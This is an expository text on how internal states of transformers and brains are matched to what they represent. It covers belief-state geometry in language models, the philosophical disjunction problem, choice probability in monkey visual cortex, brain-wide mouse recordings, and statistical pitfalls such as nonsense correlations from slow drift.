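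A belief over three hidden states is a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. For the Mess3 process, which has three hidden states and three symbols, the possible beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 and recorded its residual stream, the 64 activations that each layer reads from and adds to. They fitted a linear regression to predict the beliefs from the activations, and its predictions reproduced the fractal.

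Regression can fit activations to many shapes, so the researchers ran controls. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

The Mess3 result does not show whether the network represents beliefs or next-symbol probabilities, because an observer can calculate Mess3's beliefs exactly from those probabilities. To distinguish the two, Shai and colleagues used a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit that depends on whether the two match. It has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same next-symbol probabilities. They measured how far apart the network placed each pair of beliefs. These distances matched the distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-symbol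 probabilities. The comparison favours beliefs somewhat, because the regression had already picked out the part of the activations that fits them best, but the gap is large.

The theory specifies what information the network needs, but not where the network stores it or in what form. In this second network, the full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers. They also mention a transformer, built by hand to solve the same task, that does not encode beliefs linearly. The processes were tiny, with at most five hidden states and three symbols.

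Adding the network's anatomy to the theory makes it more specific. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, trained one-layer transformers on Mess3 and looked at the activations halfway through the layer. By then the attention step has combined information from the earlier symbols, but the layer's remaining computation hasn't run. The activations formed a fractal, but the wrong one. Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, whereas attention processes all the symbols in parallel. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore calculated what happens if each symbol shifts the starting belief independently and the shifts simply add up:

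halfway belief = starting belief + Σ (shift due to each symbol)

This reproduced the halfway pattern. The revised theory also predicted how much weight attention gives to older symbols. For one version of Mess3, each step back should reduce the weight to 55% of its previous value, so a symbol three steps further back counts for about a sixth as much. The trained network's weights matched this closely. Of these studies, this is the closest to what Gamez had in mind for the retina, although the explanation came after the odd fractal was found.

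Real input usually has several hidden causes at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the output of five independent processes into a single stream of 432 symbols. A network that tracked every combination of hidden states would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while one that tracked the five processes separately would need 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, compared with the 135 that would have been needed if the network had tracked every combination.

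To find the part of the activations that belonged to each process, the researchers varied that process's output and kept the other four fixed. This gave them an ideal decorrelated stimulus set, because they had built all five features themselves. The parts for different processes turned out to be nearly separate. But in these five processes each belief goes with exactly one set of next-symbol probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether the network represents the beliefs or the probabilities.

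The separation also holds when the processes influence each other. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on the joint behaviour of two simulated agents that react to one another, and recovered the beliefs about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. The separation broke down when they merged some of the agents' actions into coarser categories. So whether a network represents two features separately depends partly on how much detail its input preserves.

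### From artificial sequences to ordinary text

All these networks were trained only on artificial sequences. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied six open language models with ordinary training. The researchers prompted them with sequences of 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q ...", generated by 40 hidden processes. They designed 30 of these processes for the study, so the models are unlikely to have been trained on them. Probes on the last 5,000 letters recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process.

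Some of each score reflects how easy the beliefs are to decode, since probes also did surprisingly well on most kinds of process when the letters were independent or each depended only on the one before. Balcells and colleagues therefore used the same activations to test whether the models represented only the next-letter probabilities. If so, the activations shouldn't predict the beliefs any better than the true probabilities do. The activations did predict them better in two of the four families of process. In a third, this held for only about half the versions in most models, and in Mess3 no linear probe could distinguish the beliefs from the next-letter probabilities.

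Balcells and colleagues note that the ambiguity comes from the process, not the model. An observer can choose a process in which beliefs and next-letter probabilities differ more. It helps a good deal that the observer knows from theory which two features to separate.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026), Jerpelea hid a process inside readable text by pushing a language model's activations towards one of eight sparse autoencoder features while it wrote 400,000 short documents. The active feature changed about every 20 tokens (words or parts of words), always to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the documents and compared the transformer's activations with the beliefs of an ideal observer who knew the whole set-up.

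The R² was 0.49, but a control network reached 0.41 on the same documents, even though it was trained on text in which the active feature could jump to any of the other seven. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the current feature from the words, and only about 0.08 can be attributed to having learned the ring.

Jerpelea also averaged the activations for each of the eight features, and the averages formed a ring in the right order. But activations keep a trace of the previous feature, which is always a neighbour, and that trace alone would produce a ring. When Jerpelea used only the text before the first change, the obvious ring vanished, though a targeted search still found a weaker one. Out of 2,520 possible orders, the true order fitted best and explained 38% of the variation among the averages.

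Nobody can write down the process that generates ordinary English, so Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the language model Gemma-2-9B without knowing which beliefs to expect. Levinson looked for groups of sparse autoencoder features whose combined activity formed a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and 13 groups qualified for closer study. Levinson tested whether position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature in the group. Five of the 13 groups passed on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

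One of the five seemed to represent grammatical person, with corners for the first, second and third person. But the language model that checked the labels could rarely recognise the second-person corner, even in unaltered text. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. When the process is unknown, the theory predicts a shape but not what its corners represent, so the observer has to read examples and guess.

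### Flies, pellets and biological function

Even a complete list of the stimuli that activate a state may not settle what the state represents. The standard example in philosophy, which Piccinini (2022) describes in *Situated Neural Representations*, is a signal in the frog's visual system that helps the frog catch flies. Suppose the same signal occurs when an experimenter moves a small dark pellet past the frog. The signal may mean "fly" or "food", in which case it is mistaken, or it may mean "small, dark, moving thing", in which case it is accurate.

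The signal could even mean "fly or pellet". It correlates better with flies and pellets taken together than with flies alone, so correlation gives no reason to reject this odd-looking answer. The same reasoning applies to anything else that sets off the signal, and if every trigger counts as part of the meaning, the signal can never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

A similar ambiguity concerns how far back in the causal chain the represented feature lies. A flower changes the light reaching the eye, which changes activity in the retina, which changes activity deeper in the visual system. A state in the brain correlates with every link in this chain, so an observer needs some reason to say that it represents the flower rather than the light. Baker and colleagues give the example of a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch next to a dark one. The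 cell could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or a bit of texture. If representing something only means carrying information about it, the cell plausibly represents all three.

Gamez's broad definition has the same result, and his catalogue could list every match with its strength in bits. That list would be enough to predict when the frog's signal occurs, but not to decide which of the frog's snaps are mistakes.

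Many philosophers appeal to biological function to determine which feature a state represents. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping keeps animals alive. In the version Piccinini considers most successful, a state represents, roughly, the information it has the function of carrying. The frog's signal helped the frog's ancestors survive by leading them to flies, never to an experimenter's pellets, so on this view the signal doesn't represent "fly or pellet".

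Philosophers who agree that a state's function helps determine what it represents still disagree about the frog. Ruth Millikan starts from what the rest of the animal needs. Snapping feeds the frog only if there is food in front of it, so she concludes that the signal means "food". Karen Neander thinks it means "small, dark, moving thing", because the visual system can detect size, darkness and movement but not nutrition.

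Jerry Fodor objected that facts about natural selection can't determine which of these descriptions is correct. If nearly every small, dark, moving thing near the frog's ancestors was an edible fly, then a frog that snapped at flies and a frog that snapped at small, dark, moving things would have eaten the same meals and left the same number of offspring. Each side can reply with a true description of this history. Neander's side can say that the mechanism helped frogs get those meals by detecting size and movement, and conclude that detecting them is its function. Millikan's side can say that detecting them was useful only because it led to food.

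The frog's case resembles Mess3, where beliefs and next-symbol probabilities always vary together, but the ambiguity is harder to resolve. Balcells and colleagues could switch to a process that separated the two. An experimenter can separate flies from pellets, but this shows only what the signal responds to now, and no experiment can change what the frog's ancestors ate.

Some theorists conclude that signals like the frog's have no definite content, and so aren't representations. Piccinini argues instead that content only has to be definite enough for the system's purposes. On that view, a frog that never meets a pellet may not need its signal to distinguish "fly" from "small, dark, moving thing".

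## Matching internal states to outgoing data

An observer can also match internal states to what the system does. Some states correlate with a decision or a movement rather than with anything in the input. A good way to find them is to keep the stimulus the same and look for states that vary with the behaviour. For example, if Gamez's robot sees the same red cube on every trial, the cube can't explain why a neuron fires only before the eye turns left.

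deCharms and Zador (2000), in *Neural Representation and the Cortical Code*, use two imaginary neurons to show why it isn't enough to look at stimuli. Both neurons receive the same signals and respond to every stimulus in the same way, but one has no axon, the fibre that carries spikes to other cells. No tuning curve could tell them apart, yet only one of them can affect what the animal does.

Recording the animal's behaviour can reveal which of the two neurons affects it. Each neuron's firing varies a little at random. Only the connected neuron's variation carries through to the behaviour, so its firing should match the behaviour more closely. If the random variation were identical in both neurons, the observer would have to interfere with them to find out which one affects the behaviour.

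deCharms and Zador conclude that a representation must have a statistical relation to both the input and the output. Gamez's definition accepts either. Neither condition covers everything a system needs in order to work. For instance, a neuron that fires steadily ten times a second might keep a circuit synchronised, and the animal might fail at its task without it, but its firing would correlate with neither the stimulus nor the movement.

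The observer chooses the stimulus but not the animal's behaviour. Features of output that tend to occur together, such as the speed and force of a movement, are therefore harder to separate than features of input.

### Comparing a neuron's performance with the animal's

If an animal bases a judgement on certain neurons, those neurons must carry enough information to support it. Researchers can check this with a neurometric function, which shows how accurately an observer could make the same judgement from one neuron's spikes at each level of difficulty.

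Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992), in *The Analysis of Visual Motion*, measured neurometric functions for 216 neurons in three macaque monkeys. The neurons were in area MT, a part of the visual cortex where most cells prefer one direction of motion. The monkeys watched a cloud of dots for two seconds, then looked at one of two lights to report which way it was moving. Only some of the dots moved together, and the rest appeared at random positions. The share that moved together is called the coherence of the stimulus, and the task gets harder as coherence falls.

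The dots moved in either the neuron's preferred direction or the opposite direction. The researchers also matched the display's position, size and speed to each neuron, to make that neuron's activity as relevant to the task as possible.

They described the monkey's accuracy with this curve:

p = 1 − 0.5 × e^(−(c/α)^β)

Here p is the proportion of correct answers, c is the coherence, and β sets how steeply accuracy rises. The monkey is right 82% of the time when c equals α, which the researchers used as the monkey's threshold.

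To get the same curve for a neuron, they compared its spike counts for the two directions of motion at each coherence. The neuron's score is the chance that a count from a trial with motion in its preferred direction is higher than a count from a trial with the opposite motion. One neuron scored 51%, close to guessing, at 0.8% coherence and 99% at 12.8% coherence. Its threshold was 4.4% coherence, while the monkey's in the same session was 6.1%.

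Most of the neurons were about as sensitive as the monkey, though there were large exceptions. In one session the neuron's threshold was 27.0% and the monkey's was 3.1%. In another, the neuron was much more sensitive than the monkey, with a threshold of 4.7% against 13.0%.

This result makes MT a plausible source for the monkey's judgement, but doesn't show that the monkey uses any particular neuron, because even a neuron with no axon could have an excellent neurometric function. The match is also slightly puzzling, because averaging many neurons should remove much of their noise and make the monkey more sensitive than any one of them. Britten and colleagues suggest that the monkey either relies on a small number of independent neurons or pools a larger number whose noise is partly shared, so that averaging doesn't remove it.

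### Choice probability

When the dots are hard to judge, a monkey gives different answers to the same stimulus on different trials. Choice probability measures whether a neuron's firing differs between those answers. It is the probability that a spike count drawn at random from trials with one choice is higher than a count drawn at random from trials with the other, with ties counted as half.

Suppose a neuron fires 5, 7 and 8 spikes on three trials before the monkey chooses "up", and 4, 6 and 7 spikes on three trials before it chooses "down". The stimulus is the same on all six. There are nine pairs to compare:

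| | Down: 4 | Down: 6 | Down: 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up: 5** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Up: 7** | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Up: 8** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The "up" count is higher in 6.5 of the nine pairs, counting a tie as half, so the choice probability is 0.72. A neuron whose firing was unrelated to the choice would score 0.5 on average, and one that always fired more before "up" would score 1.

However, six trials are far too few to rule out chance. There are 20 ways to split these six counts evenly between the two choices, and 5 of them give a score of 0.72 or more. Researchers run the same kind of check on real data by shuffling the choices thousands of times.

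In *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, Britten, Newsome and colleagues calculated choice probabilities for 299 MT neurons in four monkeys, including the 216 from the earlier study. The average was about 0.55, and a neuron typically fired about 7% more when the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction. A shuffling test showed that choice probabilities differed reliably from 0.5 in 25% to 29% of neurons, depending on the stimulus, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Most of these neurons fired more before the monkey chose their preferred direction, as expected if they inform the choice.

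The dots could have caused this. Their positions are random, so on some trials a few extra dots drift in the preferred direction by chance, which could affect both the neuron and the monkey. To rule this out, the researchers repeatedly showed an identical pattern of dots. In 24 neurons tested with both random and repeated patterns, the choice probabilities were no different.

They also tested whether the link depends on the neuron being useful for the task. When they moved the dots outside the receptive fields of 33 neurons, the average choice probability fell to slightly below 0.5. For another 45 neurons, they changed the two directions the monkey had to tell apart so that each neuron responded similarly to both. The average fell but stayed above 0.5, perhaps because few neurons responded exactly equally to the two directions.

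### Why a neuron might predict the choice

A neuron may have a high choice probability because its spikes help determine the choice, because it only shares noise with other neurons whose spikes do, or because the choice feeds back and changes its firing.

A simple model shows how much shared noise can matter. Suppose the monkey adds up the spikes of a pool of neurons and chooses "up" if the total is above average. If the noise follows a bell curve, a neuron's choice probability is:

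choice probability = 1/2 + (2/π) × arcsin(ρ/√2)

Here ρ is the correlation between that neuron's spike count and the pool's total. With 100 neurons in the pool, all equally noisy, the results are:

| | Neuron in the pool | Similar neuron outside the pool |
|---|---|---|
| No shared noise | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Every two neurons correlate at 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Choice probability identifies the neurons that the monkey uses if noise is independent across neurons, but when neurons share even a little noise, one that has no effect on the choice scores almost as high as one that does. The average of 0.55 in the MT study would fit either a pool of about 100 independent neurons or a very large pool in which each pair of neurons has a correlation of only 0.01.

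*A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* describes wiring patterns that could create such correlations. Several neurons might receive a common signal, either from the senses or from areas closer to the decision. Even if only one neuron receives the signal, that neuron can pass it on to its neighbours, whose activity then also predicts the choice.

Britten and colleagues used timing to argue against feedback. The difference in firing appeared within about 50 milliseconds of the start of the response and stayed roughly constant for the two seconds of the stimulus. If the decision were influencing the neurons, the difference should have grown as the monkey made up its mind. There was also no difference before the dots appeared, so the monkey's expectations probably weren't responsible.

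This argument is weak because a constant difference can be partly due to feedback. *Sensory integration dynamics in a hierarchical network explains choice probabilities* (Wimmer, Compte and colleagues, 2015) describes a model in which sensory neurons and decision neurons influence each other. Early in a trial, noise in the sensory neurons affects the choice. This effect fades as feedback from the decision grows, and the two effects add up to a steady choice probability.

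Nienborg and Cumming (2009) found evidence for feedback in an experiment where monkeys judged the depth of an image. They measured how strongly the stimulus affected the choice at each moment, and how strongly neurons in visual area V2 predicted the choice. If the neurons were only passing the stimulus on to the decision, the two measures should have risen and fallen together. They moved in opposite directions, and the researchers concluded that part of the choice signal comes from something like attention.

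Another argument for the direct explanation is that more sensitive neurons tend to have higher choice probabilities, as they should if the monkey relies on them more. Britten and colleagues found this relationship overall, with a correlation of −0.33 between choice probability and threshold. It was strong in two of the monkeys but not reliable in the other two. *Task-induced neural covariability as a signature of approximate Bayesian learning and inference* shows that feedback can produce the same relationship. In that account, the brain feeds its current belief about the stimulus back to the sensory neurons, and for each neuron:

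choice probability − 1/2 ∝ d′

Here d′ is the change in the neuron's average response between the two stimuli, divided by its noise. A standard model without feedback also predicts this proportionality if the decision weights the neurons optimally, so the proportionality can't be used to distinguish that model from one with feedback.

The evidence for feedback isn't entirely consistent either. *Can Serial Dependencies in Choices and Neural Activity Explain Choice Probabilities?* cites a study in which feedback accounted for nearly all of choice probability. An animal's earlier choices influence its next one, so if the decision feeds back to sensory neurons, this influence should contribute to their choice probabilities. The paper reports no appreciable contribution. Feedback may therefore be negligible in the paper's task, or earlier choices may affect the decision by a route that doesn't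 feed back.

Both directions of influence probably contribute to choice probability, but correlation alone can't show how much each contributes. Stimulating or silencing the neurons tests causation more directly. A high choice probability is good evidence that a neuron and a choice are functionally connected, but only weak evidence that the neuron causes the choice.

### Movement and the motor cortex

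The same problem of interpretation arises closer to the muscles. In the primary motor cortex, a region that helps to control movement, neurons are tuned to the planned direction of a reach, a result that deCharms and Zador credit to Georgopoulos and his colleagues (1986). The usual description of this tuning is:

firing rate = b + k × cos(θ − θₚ)

Here θ is the direction of the reach, θₚ is the neuron's preferred direction, b is its average firing rate, and k is how strongly direction affects the firing rate. The curve is broad, so the direction can't be identified from one neuron's rate alone. If b is 10 spikes per second and k is 8, a rate of 14 could mean a reach 60° to either side of the preferred direction.

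Georgopoulos and his colleagues combined many neurons to resolve this. They treated each neuron as an arrow in its preferred direction, with a length that depends on how far its rate is above or below average, and added the arrows together. Here are four such neurons during a reach at 30°:

| Preferred direction | Spikes per second | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 16.9 | +6.9 |
| 90° | 14.0 | +4.0 |
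| 180° | 3.1 | −6.9 |
| 270° | 6.0 | −4.0 |

A negative difference reverses the arrow. The arrows therefore add up to 13.9 along the 0° axis and 8 along the 90° axis, which gives a direction of 30°.

Churchland and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, questioned whether such neurons represent features of movement at all. Single neurons in the motor cortex have complicated responses, and researchers had disagreed for years about which feature they represent. Churchland and colleagues proposed that the activity is better understood as a process that generates the movement. In such a process, the neurons' activity at one moment largely determines what it will be at the next:

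dx/dt = M × x

Here x is the list of firing rates, measured relative to their averages, and M describes how the neurons influence one another. In a two-neuron example, high activity in neuron 1 makes neuron 2's activity rise, and high activity in neuron 2 makes neuron 1's activity fall, so their activity cycles. Churchland and colleagues found a brief rhythm of this kind across the population during reaches, even though a reach isn't a rhythmic movement. The size and timing of the rhythm followed from the state of the neurons just before the reach.

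The activity of a neuron in such a cycle might match the hand's speed early in a reach and nothing recognisable a moment later, which could explain why nobody agreed on a label. Both descriptions can be accurate, though. If reaches in different directions start from different states, individual neurons will still be tuned to direction, and an observer can predict the reach from the combined arrows.

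Under Gamez's broad definition, these states are representational in either case because they help cause the movement. Churchland and colleagues' objection matters more for how the observer should label them. The label "Reach at 30°" may help predict the arm's movement but poorly describe what the neuron does.

### How widely the signals spread

Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, recorded from most of the mouse brain, because studies of a single area can't show whether the same signals are present elsewhere. Their project, the International Brain Laboratory, trained 139 mice on the same task in 12 laboratories. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre. The mouse got a drop of water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise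 and a delay for a wrong one.

The patch was sometimes faint, and on some trials it was invisible. The mice could still do better than chance on those trials because the patch was on one side 80% of the time for dozens of trials in a row. They chose the rewarded side on 58.7% of the trials with an invisible patch.

The researchers inserted 699 probes across 279 brain areas and recorded 621,733 units. Of these, 75,708 passed strict quality checks as well-isolated neurons, and the main analyses used 62,857 of those neurons, in 201 regions.

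The mice chose correctly on about 81% of trials, so the side of the patch and the direction of the turn usually went together. A decoder trained to predict the side of the patch might therefore succeed by using choice signals. To separate stimulus signals from choice signals in single neurons, the researchers compared trials that differed in only one respect, such as those with the same patch but different choices. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which, like choice probability, counts the pairs of trials in which the neuron's response was larger in one group than in the other.

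| Signal | When they looked for it | How widespread it was |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the patch | First 100 ms after it appeared | 0.5% of neurons |
| Choice | Last 100 ms before the wheel moved | 4% of neurons |
| Reward or noise | First 200 ms after it began | Nearly all regions |
| Wheel speed | From 200 ms before to 1 second after the wheel began to move | Decodable in 163 of 201 regions |

The percentages of neurons can't be compared with the counts of regions, because a region can qualify even if few of its neurons carry the signal. The figure for the patch probably underestimates how many neurons respond to visual stimuli, because the patch would have fallen outside many neurons' receptive fields. Even in the visual cortex, no more than about 10% of neurons distinguished left from right.

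The visual signal was strong in the visual thalamus after about 34 milliseconds and in the primary visual cortex after about 42. It became strong in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain only after 100 to 120 milliseconds. Activity there built up gradually, as expected if these regions help turn the stimulus into a choice.

Choice signals were strongest in the hindbrain, midbrain and cerebellum, and weaker in much of the cortex. A study limited to the cortex would have missed some of the best matches. These signals came before the wheel moved, so they can't be a response to the feel of the wheel or the movement of the patch. They might reflect the decision, preparation for the movement, or a copy of the motor command sent to other regions. Meshulam and colleagues could not determine what each region contributes.

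It is also hard to tell what the reward signals represent. They were stronger than the signals after an error, and in many regions they rose and fell about ten times a second, in time with the mouse's licking. The researchers think much of this activity reflects licking rather than the value of the reward. Movement makes signals similarly hard to interpret in many other experiments.

In most regions, more than half of the neurons correlated with movement of the nose, paw, pupil or tongue. The choice signal alone appeared in 4% of neurons, or about 2,500. An observer who matches states to behaviour across a whole brain will therefore find many candidates and have difficulty working out which ones matter.

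### Describing a feature by the words it promotes

A language model outputs tokens, so an observer can label a sparse autoencoder feature by the tokens it makes more likely, as well as by the texts that activate it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature for which the two labels differ. It is active mainly in text about competition in business and finance, but it makes words about war more likely. Together, the two labels suggest that the feature helps to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

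The cheapest way to find the promoted tokens relies on the model's last step, which turns its final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, written as a list of numbers v. The observer applies the last step directly to that direction:

w = W × LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm rescales the numbers, and W has one row for each token. To illustrate without the rescaling, suppose v is (2, −1) and the row for "war" is (1.5, −0.5). The score for "war" is 2 × 1.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 3.5. A token with the row (−1, 1) would score −3, so the feature makes it less likely. The observer then gives the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tokens to another language model, which writes a description.

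This shortcut ignores whatever the model's later layers do to the feature, and it works less well for features in early layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore also turned the feature up while the model read 32 random snippets of text, and recorded which tokens' scores changed most. This takes more computation but measures the feature's actual effect on the scores.

They compared these descriptions with the usual kind on about 12,000 features and neurons from four language models, using two tests. In the input test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation than the other five. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature and two random features, one at a time, and collected the text that the model wrote. A second language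 model then had to pick which of the three texts matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test, and descriptions based on promoted tokens did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Descriptions that drew on both sources generally did best. For Gemma-2, one of the four models, combining them improved scores on both tests by 6% to 10% over the best single method. The researchers also cite Huang and colleagues (2023), who found that neurons labelled from their inputs often had no causal influence on the concepts in their labels.

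The two kinds of description still overlap a good deal. The researchers read both descriptions for 100 Gemma-2 features that had passed both tests and judged 41 pairs to be similar. In 23 pairs the tokens suggested a broader concept than the texts did, and in another 23 the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13 had no clear relation.

Looking at outputs also helps with features that seem never to activate. These "dead" features made up as much as 29% of the features in some autoencoders for Gemma-2. An observer has no activating texts to read for them, but can still calculate which tokens they promote. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used those tokens to write 1,600 prompts for each of 1,850 dead features. At least one prompt activated 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9% of those in another part of the network. One success in 1,600 attempts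 is a lenient standard, but it shows that many of these features can activate and that the original collection of texts just hadn't included anything that activated them.

Both tests are fairly rough. A description passes the input test even if the difference in activation is tiny, and the researchers describe the output test as noisy. Token-based descriptions also can't capture everything. For example, a feature that tracks how far the model has read into a text may not promote any particular word.

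## Correlations that do not reveal a representation

An internal state can correlate closely with a feature it has nothing to do with, because unrelated signals sometimes drift together. In other cases the correlation is real but misinterpreted, for instance because the neuron tracks an unrecorded movement, or because a decoder learned to compute the feature on its own.

### Slow drift

In *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, Meijer (2021) compared the firing of 40,010 neurons in 58 mice with the prices of Bitcoin and Ethereum during each recording. About 70% of the neurons correlated significantly with each price. Meijer meant this as a warning. Prices and firing rates both change slowly, and two such signals can easily rise or fall together throughout a recording. The statistician Udny Yule named such results "nonsense correlations" in 1926.

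To see how large the effect can be, take two unrelated series that both follow this rule:

x(t) = 0.95 × x(t−1) + new random noise

Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive series. Values 14 steps apart still correlate at about 0.49, so each sample largely repeats the ones before it. *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* gives a formula for the number of independent samples that such data are worth:

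effective N = N × (1 − a×b) / (1 + a×b)

Here a and b are the coefficients of the two series. If both are 0.95, then 1,000 samples are equivalent to about 51 independent ones. An ordinary 5% test is calibrated for 1,000 independent samples, so any correlation stronger than 0.062 counts as significant. But chance correlations between these series have a standard deviation of about 0.14, so about 66% of unrelated pairs pass the test. The correct threshold for these series is about 0.27.

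Real recordings rarely drift according to such a simple rule. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* describes a more general test, which estimates how strongly each series correlates with itself at every delay and calculates the effective sample size from these estimates.

If only one of the two series drifts, a×b is zero and all 1,000 samples count as independent. An observer who changes the stimulus at random from one moment to the next therefore avoids the extra false positives that drift can cause, however slowly the neuron drifts. When Meijer replaced the prices with random numbers, only 4.9% of neurons correlated with them, about what a test at the 5% level should produce by chance.

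Some experiments need a variable that changes slowly. In the International Brain Laboratory's task, for example, the striped patch appeared more often on one side for dozens of trials in a row. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes how slow changes can produce a misleading correlation. If the electrode shifts and loses a neuron after 100 trials, and the patch happened to appear more often on the left during those trials, the neuron will seem to prefer the left.

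Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, tested ten possible remedies on simulated data. Each session had 200 trials and ten neurons with slowly drifting firing rates. The behavioural variable was unrelated to the neurons, and either switched between two values every 50 to 70 trials or drifted continuously. A standard regression test found a significant link in every one of 1,000 sessions, for both kinds of variable. Testing on held-out data, the usual protection against overfitting, often failed too:

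| Check | False positives, switching variable | False positives, drifting variable |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out trials chosen at random | 100% | 100% |
| Hold out runs of consecutive trials | 54% | 92% |
| Predict later trials from earlier ones | 1% | 61% |
| Linear shift test | 2.7% | 2.9% |

Testing on held-out trials often fails to expose an accidental correlation, because those trials come from the same session and the match continues into them. Shuffling one of the signals in time doesn't work well either. When Meijer tested each neuron against shuffled prices, 41.5% still counted as correlated with the real price. A shuffled price jumps from minute to minute, so it correlates with a slowly changing neuron far less often than an unrelated slow signal would. Subtracting the drift beforehand helps only if the observer can model it very accurately.

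Harris found that the most reliable remedy was the pseudosession test, which works only if the experimenter generated one of the variables at random. The experimenter reruns the same random procedure many times to produce sequences that the animal never experienced. If the neurons predict the real sequence better than nearly all of these, the link is probably genuine. It is also causal, because nothing else could have influenced a random sequence.

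Experimenters can't randomise an animal's running speed or choices. For these, Harris suggests session permutation, which pairs the neural activity from one session with the behaviour from another. He recommends at least five sessions, which allow 120 pairings. Meijer similarly used prices from other dates, and the share of significant neurons fell to 5.6%. But if recording quality and the animal's performance both decline from session to session, the true pairing will fit best for that reason alone.

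The linear shift test needs only one session. It compares a stretch of behaviour with the neural activity at the same time, and then with activity from slightly earlier and later. A genuine link should fit best with no shift. The test is valid if one of the signals has no consistent trend across the session. It reduced Meijer's figure to 4.2%. In Harris's simulations, it detected all the genuine links with the switching variable and 89% of those with the drifting one.

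The standard pseudosession test doesn't suit Gamez's robot, because the robot's eye movements change what its camera sees next. A newly drawn sequence of images wouldn't fit the movements the eye made. Harris and Miller (2023) describe a version of the test, called conditional randomisation, for experiments in which the stimuli depend on the subject's earlier actions.

### Movements that nobody recorded

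In *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice that were in darkness or facing a grey screen. They filmed the mice's faces and used the movements to predict the neurons' activity. Sixteen dimensions of facial movement predicted 21% of the total variance, or 31% of the reliable part, the part neurons share with one another. Running speed, pupil size and whisking together predicted only 11% of the total, so tracking only those would have missed about half of the effect.

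When the mice saw pictures, the same neurons carried signals about both the pictures and the mice's movements. Across the population, these signals were easier to separate because they overlapped in only one dimension, a general rise or fall in activity. Stringer and colleagues trained a decoder to tell 32 pictures apart. Its error rate was 10% when it used only the stimulus dimensions and 57% when it used only the movement dimensions.

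Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019), in *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, studied mice during a task. The mice licked one of two spouts to report which side a light or sound had come from, while the researchers imaged activity across the surface of the cortex. They then fitted an encoding model with three groups of variables:

| Variables | Variance explained alone | Variance lost when removed from the full model |
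|---|---|---|
| Task (such as stimulus and choice) | 17.6% | 2.9% |
| Movements the task required | 17.3% | 3.6% |
| Other movements | 38.3% | 17.8% |

Using only the task variables would attribute 17.6% of the variance to them, but movements can account for all but 2.9 percentage points of that. Averaging over trials doesn't separate the effects of the task from those of movement, because mice make some of these movements at the same point in every trial. For example, the light on its own predicted activity in the part of the cortex that processes touch on the mouth, probably because the mice moved after seeing it.

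Musall and colleagues checked their model with held-out data and shuffling. Neither rules out nonsense correlations, so slow drift may have inflated some of these figures. Drift probably doesn't explain most of the result, because the other movements were still the most predictive group when the researchers limited the model to discrete events, such as individual bouts of whisking.

The remedy is to record the movements and ask whether the neuron still carries information about the stimulus once the movement is known. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience*, give the measure for this, conditional mutual information:

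I(S;R|M) = H(R|M) − H(R|S,M)

Here H(R|M) is the uncertainty about the response R, in bits, when the observer knows the movement M, and H(R|S,M) is the uncertainty when they also know the stimulus S. Suppose a mouse licks on 90% of trials with picture A and 10% of trials with picture B, and a neuron fires on every trial with a lick and on no others. The picture and the neuron's response share 0.53 bits, nearly twice as much as for the neuron that fired on 80% of red trials and 20% of blue ones. But once the observer knows whether the mouse licked, knowing the picture doesn't reduce their uncertainty about the response, so the conditional mutual information is zero.

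The extent of the problem varies between species. *A Standardized Nonvisual Behavioral Event Is Broadcasted Homogeneously across Cortical Visual Areas* reports that 47% of the neurons recorded in mouse visual areas were active when the mice fidgeted. Talluri, Kang and colleagues (2023) found that movement had very little influence on visual cortex activity in macaques (*Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements*), which is reassuring for the studies of monkeys judging moving dots.

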